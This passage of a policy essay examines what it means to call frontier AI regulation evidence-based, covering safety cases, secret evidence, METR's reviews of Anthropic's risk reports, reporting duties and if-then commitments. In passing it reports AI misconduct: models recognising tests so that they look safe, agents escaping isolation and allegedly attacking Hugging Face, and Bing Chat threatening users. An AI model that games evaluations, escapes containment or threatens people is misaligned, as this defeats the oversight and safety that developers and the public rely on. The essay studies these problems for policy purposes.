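Bloc 3 puts the disclosure law last because it thinks a weak law gives people a false sense of security. Two of the three blocs prefer the strict law to the disclosure law, two prefer the disclosure law to no law, and two prefer no law to the strict one. Each bloc's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so the order of the votes may decide the result. The chamber can still meet Gade's second condition, which requires only one outcome that it wants, but nobody can defend the final choice as the one the chamber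 preferred overall.

A president can decide alone, but his preferences may differ from those of his supporters. Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back away from the May order, while much of his movement favoured regulating AI. Gade's test would take Trump's preference as given. Gade himself thinks the public's preferences ought to guide policy, so a supporter who wanted the order signed could accept that backing away served Trump's aims and still object that her own preferences should have guided the decision.

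### When a standard is safer but costs more

Most policymakers want safety, low cost and access to new models, but a standard will rarely improve all three. It could, for example, delay access. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK or not at all, although regulation may not always be the reason.

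Gade's example of conflicting aims was reducing recidivism and limiting cost. In this invented case, two legislators, Ruth and Tom, agree completely on the evidence about a proposed standard. Ruth would pay $50 million to prevent a serious incident and $10 million to avoid a week's delay in new models. Tom would pay $30 million to prevent the incident and $40 million to avoid the delay.

| Outcome, compared with the present rules | Value to Ruth | Value to Tom |
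|---|---|---|
| 3 fewer serious incidents a year | +$150 million | +$90 million |
| $60 million more in compliance costs a year | −$60 million | −$60 million |
| 2 weeks' more delay a year | −$20 million | −$80 million |
| Total | +$70 million | −$50 million |

Ruth and Tom can both call the standard evidence-based when it comes to incidents, and the present rules evidence-based when it comes to cost and delay, but Ruth votes for the standard and Tom votes against it. More research on incidents might change one of their votes.

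Accountants can measure the $60 million in the table quite closely, but the figure of three incidents would probably be an inference. If the true number could be anywhere from one to five, Ruth's total could be anywhere from −$30 million to +$170 million. Leaving incidents out until someone has counted them properly would value them at zero, and the standard would then appear to lose $80 million a year.

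Catastrophes could outweigh everything else in the table. Suppose the standard also reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000 each year. If the catastrophe caused $1 billion in damage, just enough to meet SB 53's definition, the reduction would be worth $100,000 a year and Tom would not change his mind. If it caused $1 trillion in damage, the reduction would be worth $100 million a year, and his total would rise from −$50 million to +$50 million. His vote would then depend on how large a disaster he has in mind and on a probability that nobody can measure directly.

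Official statements of aims seldom contain weights like these. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote to the committee in September that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people" (Narayan, 2026). Taken literally, this would justify any sacrifice for the smallest gain in safety. No government behaves that way, so citizens can't tell from the phrase how much growth ministers would give up.

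Gade thinks researchers should ask policymakers how much weight they give each preference before collecting any evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has not yet done the equivalent for frontier AI. The first gap it lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and it says the government must define these and answer to Parliament for its decision.

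## What counts as a sound account, and can one be given when evidence is secret?

A minister who has comparative evidence and a stated aim still has to explain how the evidence supports her policy. Gade says little about what makes such an explanation sound, but most of what it must contain follows from his other two conditions.

### The parts of an account

A sound account must identify the policy and the alternative it is compared with, the outcome on which they differ, and the preference that makes this outcome matter. It must also describe the evidence, including its type, since listeners will treat a trial differently from a forecast. Finally, it must include the steps of reasoning from the evidence to the difference between the two policies.

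Suppose a minister wants to make developers monitor the AI agents that they use internally. "A leading company monitors its agents," she says, "and it has had no catastrophe." Her listeners can't tell whether the company would have been just as safe without monitoring. A full account, with invented evidence, might look like this:

| Part | What the minister would have to say |
|---|---|
| Policy and comparator | Compulsory monitoring, compared with letting each company decide |
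| Outcome | Escapes by agents that nobody notices for more than a day |
| Preference | She wants fewer of these escapes and accepts the cost of monitoring |
| Evidence and its type | An experiment at one company, where monitors caught 80% of the escapes that staff had staged |
| Steps | Monitors catch real escapes about as well as staged ones; staff act on the alerts; some companies would monitor less without the rule |

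Logicians call an argument sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. Under Gade's test, as under Cartwright's theory of evidence, the minister's premises need only be well supported, provided she claims no more than the weakest one allows. The weakest premise in the table is probably the assumption that some companies would monitor less without the rule, because the experiment provides no evidence about it.

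The minister doesn't have to understand the experiment herself. Gade accepted Neal's point about intermediaries and rejects a claim on this ground only if the policymaker can't explain it, "not even with the support of others". The minister could refer a doubtful listener to the people who ran the experiment, if they are free to answer.

### A true conclusion with an unsound account

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains a long argument about the company's own models. One part concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims. For example, it thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment running through all of their behaviour. It also thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that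 staff know about or that appears only in certain situations.

Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the training it actually used, and its tests of the finished models. Several lines of evidence are much stronger than one only if they can fail independently. If two tests would each miss a badly misaligned model 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if both miss it because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, both could still miss it 20% of the time. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

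Writing for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

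Two people can agree that a risk is low and disagree about almost everything that follows from that. In an invented example, the risk is the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, multiplied by the chance that it is capable of it and the chance that monitoring fails to stop it.

| | Safe because the model is weak | Safe because it behaves well and staff watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 10% | 0.1% |
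| Chance that the model is able | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance that monitoring fails | 50% | 10% |
| Risk today | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Risk today without monitoring | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly able | 5% | 0.01% |

A company that believed the right-hand explanation when the left-hand one was true would be correct about today's risk but would underestimate the later model's risk by a factor of 500.

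The explanation also affects the case for a monitoring rule. Monitoring reduces today's risk by 0.045 percentage points in the right-hand column but by only 0.005 in the left-hand one. A legislator who cites Anthropic's low risk as evidence for compulsory monitoring therefore needs something like the right-hand explanation, but METR's reviewers leaned towards the left-hand one. She could still have a good case, because on the left-hand figures monitoring would cut the later model's risk from 10% to 5%. However, she would have to defend a forecast about future models, and current models' good record would hardly help her.

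The reviewers' doubt about Anthropic's methods matters because a reassuring result is strong evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. A reassuring result should lower her estimate to about 1% if the assessment would detect a high risk 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would do so 20% of the time.

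In a May review, METR (2026) accepted a conclusion of Anthropic's but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had argued in a February report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

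An official who had read only Anthropic's February report could therefore have reached the right conclusion without a sound account of it. If she had also read METR's test results, she could have given a much better account of it.

Low risk also doesn't settle whether a company must take further precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a law like SB 53, which holds developers to frameworks with thresholds they choose themselves, a disagreement about a threshold could matter even when everyone agrees about the present danger.

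### What safety cases add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer usually divides this claim into smaller ones, explains how they establish it, and gives evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, long before the offshore oil industry adopted it.

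In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

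OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

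Setting out the steps of an argument makes gaps easier to find. The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so a safety case that relied on them would also need evidence that someone would notice the problem and give the order in time. California alleges that OpenAI did not notice July's attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face reported it.

Feakins and colleagues think much of the work on frontier AI safety cases leaves such gaps. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that many proposals address only whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because the test planes didn't crash. Similarly, an AI safety case should cover how the developer trained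 the model and what it will do after release. OpenAI's plan partly addresses this objection because it starts during training.

A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and co-authors reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both may be right, because a company that writes the case only when it is ready to release a model has a strong incentive to look for supporting evidence and stop when it finds enough.

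Even an excellent safety case doesn't meet Gade's first condition. If R(A) is the risk under a set of safeguards A, and T is the highest acceptable risk, a safety case supports the claim that

R(A) ≤ T.

A comparison with another set of safeguards, B, supports a different claim:

R(A) < R(B).

Option A can have a risk below a threshold T without being safer than option B, and it can be safer than B without meeting T. Suppose that T is one catastrophe in 10,000 years. If the risk is 0.8 catastrophes per 10,000 years under A and 0.2 under B, a developer could write a successful safety case for A although B is four times as safe. If the risk is 3 under A and 10 under B, an honest developer could not write one for A, although A is a much better choice. The value of T is also a preference, so testing cannot determine it.

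A policymaker could still get comparative evidence from safety cases if a developer wrote one for a model with a safeguard and another for the same model without it. But to support a law that *requires* safety cases, she would need evidence about how developers behave with and without such a law.

### Why companies keep evidence secret

Some safety evidence is dangerous to publish. A list of the requests that got past a model's filters would help attackers, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon might reveal part of how to make one.

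Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a race between developers might consider that a safety reason too. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, because either could lead Anthropic to remove the same passages.

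METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR has developed some ways to limit the problems that secret evidence causes. In a 2025 review, METR tried to mark every place where its conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence, which included internal documents and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a later pilot study of agents used inside four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For the October assessment, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

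Such statements matter because the missing evidence can count against the public account. Some examples that Anthropic left out of its public August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have checked every step of the public version and still been too confident in the monitoring.

### Making secret evidence checkable

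In most machine learning research, the more important a result is, the more people expect its authors to share what others need to check it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reverse often holds for frontier AI safety, and calls this an "evidential inversion". A company may announce, for example, that outside testers found its model's help with weapons did not exceed the company's danger threshold, but it hardly ever publishes the test protocol or the reason for the threshold.

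They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to make authors list each safety claim in a paper, its scope and the material needed to evaluate it. Authors would publish this material by default. If publication would be dangerous, they would instead show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions. If they couldn't share it even in confidence, they would have to weaken the claim. They could still mention their experience as context, but not as evidence that a model was below a danger threshold or had adequate safeguards.

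A legislator could apply the same rule to her claims about a standard. The rule seems fair because it lets companies keep dangerous material private without letting them use it to support strong public conclusions. It would also discourage excessive secrecy, since a company that wanted to call its safeguards adequate would have to let somebody check them.

Reproducing a result won't always expose an error. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a second team may get the same misleading result.

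### Is it enough if only insiders can check?

Gade's third condition probably allows an account that only a few people can check, since others may help give it. But secrecy prevents the transparency he wants, because people who never see the evidence can't judge it and can only decide whether to trust the person who saw it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR doesn't deserve that role because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

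These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker ones to believing its October review of the misalignment argument. Anthropic had the right to veto that review and redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. A company has little reason to veto praise, so the public learns less from praise published under a veto than from criticism, and much of this review was critical. The veto is more worrying for other reviews, because the public might never learn about one that a company had blocked.

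The reviewers had also seen only Anthropic's internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given METR researchers employee-level access to its systems. The access lets them check more of the evidence themselves but makes them more dependent on the company's goodwill. A state could reduce that dependence by setting the rules for reviewers itself. OpenAI has supported two California bills of this kind, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

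An account based on secret evidence seems enough to support a modest claim if reviewers outside the company can check it, publish their disagreements, and tell the public whether the secret evidence affected their conclusions. An account that only the company can check isn't enough.

### A model account

A legislator who wants better information about AI risk could use METR's reviews to support a narrow claim about outside review. Her account might read:

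> I call compulsory outside review of developers' risk reports evidence-based because I have some evidence that it is better at finding faults in the reports than letting developers publish them unreviewed. I want officials to have accurate information about AI risk, and I accept some cost and delay to get it. My evidence is two case studies of one company, which is much weaker than a trial. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had relied too heavily on a small survey. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues found that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker once they considered evidence the public had not seen. Anthropic had written both reports before these reviews, so I infer that without the reviews the public would probably have learned of the problems later or never. The weakest step in my argument is assuming that my law will work in the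 same way. It will only do so if reviewers get similar access to companies that did not volunteer, and are free to publish what they find. Anyone can read the two reviews, but not all the material behind them. I do not claim that outside review prevents accidents, because I have no evidence that it does.

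## Must a standard wait until it can be called evidence-based?

A legislator who can't give an account like that one may still have good reason to vote for a standard. Gade's test is about whether she may call the standard evidence-based, which he treats as a separate question from whether to adopt it. If she calls an untested law evidence-based, she misleads people about how much she knows. She can avoid this by saying openly that she is acting on a guess, which may be a sensible one.

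How much evidence a legislator should want before adopting a standard depends on the burdens the standard would impose and on what may happen while she waits. Whether the standard passes the test for being called evidence-based is a poor guide to when to act. Requiring every policy to pass would block nearly every new law if only tested comparisons counted as evidence, but rather little if inferred comparisons counted too, because one weak inference is enough to pass.

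### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is that acting early may entrench a bad rule, and waiting may leave people exposed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the dilemma to AI changing quickly while evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them emerges slowly. More than 100 experts guided the report, which recommends no particular policy.

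Waiting helps only if better evidence will arrive, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why it may not. Developers withhold much of what they know, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't repeat the work. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. Postponing a vote for two years doesn't solve any of these problems.

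Waiting can also produce false reassurance. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of this good record. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the same calculation used earlier for years without a catastrophe.

Passing a law doesn't guarantee better evidence. Several governments have introduced disclosure and incident-reporting rules since January 2025, but Bengio and colleagues think these are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

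### Limits on developers and duties to report

The seventeen researchers' call for strong evidence of risks appeared in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They applied it only to "highly committal policy", because they feared major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good. They didn't define that phrase, but they clearly didn't mean every rule, since the same article supports transparency requirements for advanced models, suggests a registry of capable models, and calls for a system to report harms after release.

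In July 2025 all seventeen and three new co-authors went further, urging governments to use policy to produce evidence faster, for instance by making large companies disclose more about their safety practices and protecting independent researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction.

Casper and colleagues sharply criticise the 2024 article but end up close to this position. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a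 reason not to postpone process rules, because these rules help supply the missing understanding.

One of their examples is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant launched in February 2023. It sometimes threatened users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose problems. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers that a court might later see, so a company that investigates its own product thoroughly may create evidence against itself. A duty to document risks would remove the advantage of not investigating them.

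Casper and colleagues list fifteen duties and institutions of this kind, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Most of SB 53 would count as process regulation. California's November recommendations would add the power to shut down a dangerous model, which is substantive regulation.

Some process rules, however, are hard to classify. One of the fifteen proposals would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. A company that could lose a lawsuit because its rivals had stronger filters would soon feel pressure to strengthen its own. Casper and colleagues want this to happen, and it may be a good idea, but a rule that influences companies this much needs more justification than one requiring nutrition labels.

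ARI, by contrast, objects that SB 53 doesn't oblige a company to reduce a risk it has reported. A legislator who thinks the danger is close may reasonably find a pure reporting law too weak. She can use the distinction between process and substance to identify which rules need less evidence, but not to show that those rules are enough.

### Are reporting duties almost free?

The case for adopting process rules early depends on the rules imposing little burden. Casper and colleagues consider a rule requiring developers to register any system above a certain cost or amount of computing power. They write that some companies would do more paperwork than regulators intended, but call this downside "practically negligible" beside the large risks from AI. They give no figures for the burden.

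They also compare the cost with the wrong thing. A rule is worth having if

r × H > C,

where C is its cost, H is the harm from a catastrophe, and r is the amount by which the rule reduces the chance of one. Suppose a reporting duty costs developers $20 million a year in total and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The duty then has to reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least one in 50,000. That seems a low bar. But a duty that changes nobody's behaviour, and gives officials nothing they can use, doesn't clear it, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

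Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that fifteen such duties would be too burdensome by arguing that process rules are generally much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. This is a fair reply for those three companies, but it is less convincing for a company that has made no such promises. If every company were already doing these things, the law would add little.

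The burden of reporting also depends on a company's size. If reporting cost each company $2 million a year, that would be at most 0.4% of revenue for a firm above SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 40% for a start-up earning $5 million. Casper's claim is therefore much more plausible for laws that exempt small companies. Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to study how much disclosure gives useful information without too much overhead. Now that companies are complying with SB 53, someone could ask them what they spend.

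A reporting duty has drawbacks besides its cost. The people who write the reports may be the same people who would otherwise be testing models. A detailed registry would be attractive to thieves. A legislature that has passed a disclosure law may feel that it has dealt with AI and put off a stronger law. None of these drawbacks looks large enough to rule out a well-designed reporting duty, but they are reasons to choose the questions carefully.

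The second common objection is regulatory creep, the worry that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues agree that creep is real, but they answer that later rules would come from people persuaded by the reports, and that it would be strange to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses. They are right that nobody should suppress information for fear of how voters will react. But most of what companies report will be evidence of hazards, and a frightening report could lead a legislature to adopt the first strict rule somebody proposes, with no evidence that the rule would help. The best protection is to insist on a comparison when the legislature is considering that rule.

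### Do calls for evidence serve delay?

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and suspect that many are really calls for no policy. They point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks, and that the article didn't disclose these ties. An updated version said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what the affiliations were.

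Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong or that it was meant to delay regulation. A group that wanted delay would be unlikely to recommend transparency requirements and a registry.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities and others sent to US federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policymaking, which they describe as "a potential delay tactic".

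The study shows an inconsistency more clearly than a delaying tactic. Tran and colleagues didn't record which policies the comments supported, so they can't say whether the businesses that cited little were trying to delay anything. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, so some firms may leave the research to their associations. Citation counts also leave out companies' descriptions of their own systems, which may be the most useful information they can give a regulator. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies were using comments to overwhelm officials with technical information.

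Asking what evidence would change someone's mind is a better way to find out whether they want evidence or delay. The news site Transformer proposes roughly this, arguing that people who are serious about evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers for action, and that we should doubt the motives of those who refuse. Bommasani and colleagues do fairly well on this test. They proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses. However, they left the blueprint for others to write, and Casper and colleagues found the proposal too vague to use.

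Supporters of regulation who would favour a strict law whatever researchers found aren't relying on evidence either.

### The parachute argument

The best-known argument against waiting for trials comes from a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. Smith and Pell (2003) searched the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for a crossover trial, in which each volunteer would jump once with a parachute and once with a placebo.

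The joke works against anyone who thinks only randomised trials count, but not against Gade, who accepts any type of comparative evidence. People know what usually happens to someone who falls from an aircraft with a parachute and without one, and they know that a parachute works by slowing the fall. A government that issued parachutes to its pilots could therefore call the policy evidence-based.

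Medicine occasionally produces something similar. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for one form of rectal cancer. After treatment, doctors could find no remaining cancer in any of the first 12 patients, and none had gone on to the usual surgery. If another treatment cleared the cancer in a quarter of such patients (an invented figure), it would clear it in all 12 by chance about once in 17 million times. A trial is most useful when the effect is modest and chance or patient selection could easily explain it.

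Doctors claim much more often than is justified that a treatment is like a parachute, so obviously effective that it needs no trial. They have made this comparison in print for at least 35 medical practices. Researchers had run or planned trials of 22 of these, and only six of the practices showed a clear benefit, while five failed.

Most frontier AI standards look even less like parachutes. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is without them, and they depend on several steps, any of which may fail. A developer has to comply, an official has to read the report, and an attacker has to have no other option. Cutting a test environment off from the internet comes closest to a parachute, because an agent with no connection can't attack another company's servers. But OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents in July, and they reached Hugging Face anyway. Somebody still needed to check that the isolation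 was working, even though the mechanism was obvious.

### What waiting is worth

A legislator who admits that she is guessing can still work out whether to wait for a better guess. Suppose a rule costs 10 and has an even chance of averting harm worth 30. Otherwise it does nothing. All the numbers here are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars. Adopting the rule now is worth

0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5.

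Now suppose that a perfect test could show whether the rule works. If legislators waited for the result, they would adopt the rule only if it worked, gaining 30 − 10 = 20 half the time and nothing the other half. Waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × 20 − L = 10 − L,

where L is the expected loss from the delay. Waiting is better only if L is less than 5.

L depends on how long the test takes. If the rule's costs and benefits are spread evenly over ten years and the rule works, each year of delay loses 2, a tenth of the net gain of 20. The rule has an even chance of working, so the expected loss is 1 per year. Legislators should wait for a two-year test but not for a six-year one. Directly testing whether a rule prevents catastrophes would take centuries, so waiting for that test means, in practice, never adopting the rule.

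Real tests are also sometimes wrong. If the test were right only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 7 − L, so it would be the better choice only if L, the loss from delay, was under 2. A test that was right less than two-thirds of the time would be worth nothing here, because legislators should adopt the rule whatever the result.

Irreversible harm can change the decision completely. Suppose there is also a 2% chance, during the two years of testing, of a catastrophe that costs 1,000 and that the rule would prevent if it works. Adopting the rule now is then worth an extra

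0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10.

Legislators who wait get none of this, and a good test result can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened. A third option may be to adopt the rule now, test it while it is in force, and repeal it if it proves useless.

| | Two-year test | Six-year test | Two-year test, with a risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Wait for the test | 8 | 4 | 8 |
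| Adopt now, test, repeal if useless | 9 | 7 | 19 |

The last row is best in every case because a useless rule costs only 1 a year until its repeal, whereas each year without a useful rule costs 2. The result would not hold for a rule that was very expensive to introduce, such as one that made every developer rebuild its data centres. It also assumes that the legislature would repeal a useless rule. Companies that sell audits would lobby to keep compulsory audits, and so might developers that had already paid to comply and wanted new competitors to have to pay too.

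The catastrophe column needs particular caution because the 2% and the 1,000 are guesses, and a large enough guess makes any rule look worthwhile. A careful legislator would run the same calculation for harms the rule might cause. If the rule had a 1% chance of causing the same catastrophe by letting a reckless developer take the lead, the expected loss would be 10, and the extra benefit would disappear.

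### Building the comparison into the law

Legislators who want to test a rule while it is in force have to plan for the test when they write the law. Otherwise they end up like California, which has no count of incidents from before SB 53 and almost no developers the law doesn't cover to use as a comparison.

Introducing a duty in stages can create a comparison. Suppose a law requires twelve developers to monitor their internal agents, and a lottery chooses six to start in January and six to start a year later. If monitoring did nothing, the chance that all six early starters would have smaller rises in incidents than the other six is one in 924, or about 0.1%. An even split is a much stronger test than leaving out only one company, and the result could meet the usual 5% standard even with some overlap between the groups. The lottery also prevents cautious companies from volunteering to go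 first, which could skew the comparison.

Six developers would go without the duty for a year, which is hard to defend if the danger is immediate. Some of them might also comply early to prepare, which would make the test understate the duty's effect. Legislators could reduce both problems by testing smaller units than companies. For example, an inspector could visit a random half of each developer's test environments without notice, and researchers could compare how many faults turned up later in each half. This would give researchers a much larger sample than comparing developers, and no company would gain an advantage over another.

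Illinois is phasing in its law by duty rather than by company, so audits begin for every large developer at once, in January 2028. That leaves all of 2027 to collect baseline data, if someone decides what to count before the year begins.

Legislators should name in the law the outcome to be measured, who will count it and who will analyse the results. For the Illinois audits, the outcome might be the number of serious faults that outsiders find in a developer's safety procedures, using the same checklist in 2027 and 2028. As in a clinical trial, naming the outcome in advance would stop either side from picking a convenient one later. Federal agencies in the United States already have to write plans for gathering evidence and appoint a chief evaluation officer, so a federal AI law would not need to create new posts or procedures for this.

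An expiry date makes the third row of the table more realistic. The law lapses after, say, four years unless the legislature renews it, so the people who want to keep it have to show that it helped. But four years without an incident would reveal very little about the risk of catastrophe, and a rule that was working could lapse because nothing had gone wrong. Companies might also delay expensive changes, hoping the law would lapse. Legislators can limit these risks by deciding at the start which result would justify renewal and choosing one common enough to measure in four years. For a cheap reporting duty, a compulsory review may be better than automatic expiry.

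### If-then commitments

Legislators can also agree on a response before the evidence for it exists. Companies do this in safety frameworks when they promise specified protections for any model that reaches a stated capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains how such promises could work, whether voluntary or enforced by regulators. In its main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions must not release or even keep the model.

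The approach is appealing because people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the safeguards will soon be compulsory, while someone who doesn't expect it ever to arrive thinks the commitment will require little more than some testing. Transformer calls the approach evidence-based because no restrictions apply until there is evidence that they should.

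That isn't enough to pass Gade's test. The evidence that triggers the commitment shows that a hazard exists, but it doesn't show that the promised safeguards would reduce the danger more than some other response. An if-then rule can meet Gade's first condition only if somebody has compared those safeguards with an alternative. There is time to do this before the trigger is reached. Researchers could compare two sets of filters on harmless laboratory tasks now, and legislators could write the better set into the rule.

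Testing whether a model has reached the trigger is also difficult. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and ask them to make a real weapon, which nobody can allow. The Carnegie Endowment suggests substitutes ranging from laboratory work with a harmless organism, as in the Active Site trial, to simple question tests. Because the cheaper tests are less accurate, it recommends a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory when a model seems to be approaching the trigger.

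Companies' experience with their own commitments has been mixed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such commitments, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create "forcing functions". A company that had said certain safeguards were necessary would work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. But strict consequences also gave companies a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its framework in February 2026, since declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

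Developers can easily pass a vague trigger without acting on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since shown such behaviours or come close while development continued. Hindsight makes this argument a little too easy, because people may have learned since 2020 that some of these behaviours were less dangerous than they sounded. But it shows why a trigger should specify a test and a score.

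A law could remove some of the weaknesses of voluntary commitments. It would bind competitors in the same country, which would ease Anthropic's worry about falling behind. Developers elsewhere could still go ahead. A law could also take the decision about thresholds away from the companies. An outside tester whose fee didn't depend on the result, as Illinois requires of its auditors, would have much less reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold.
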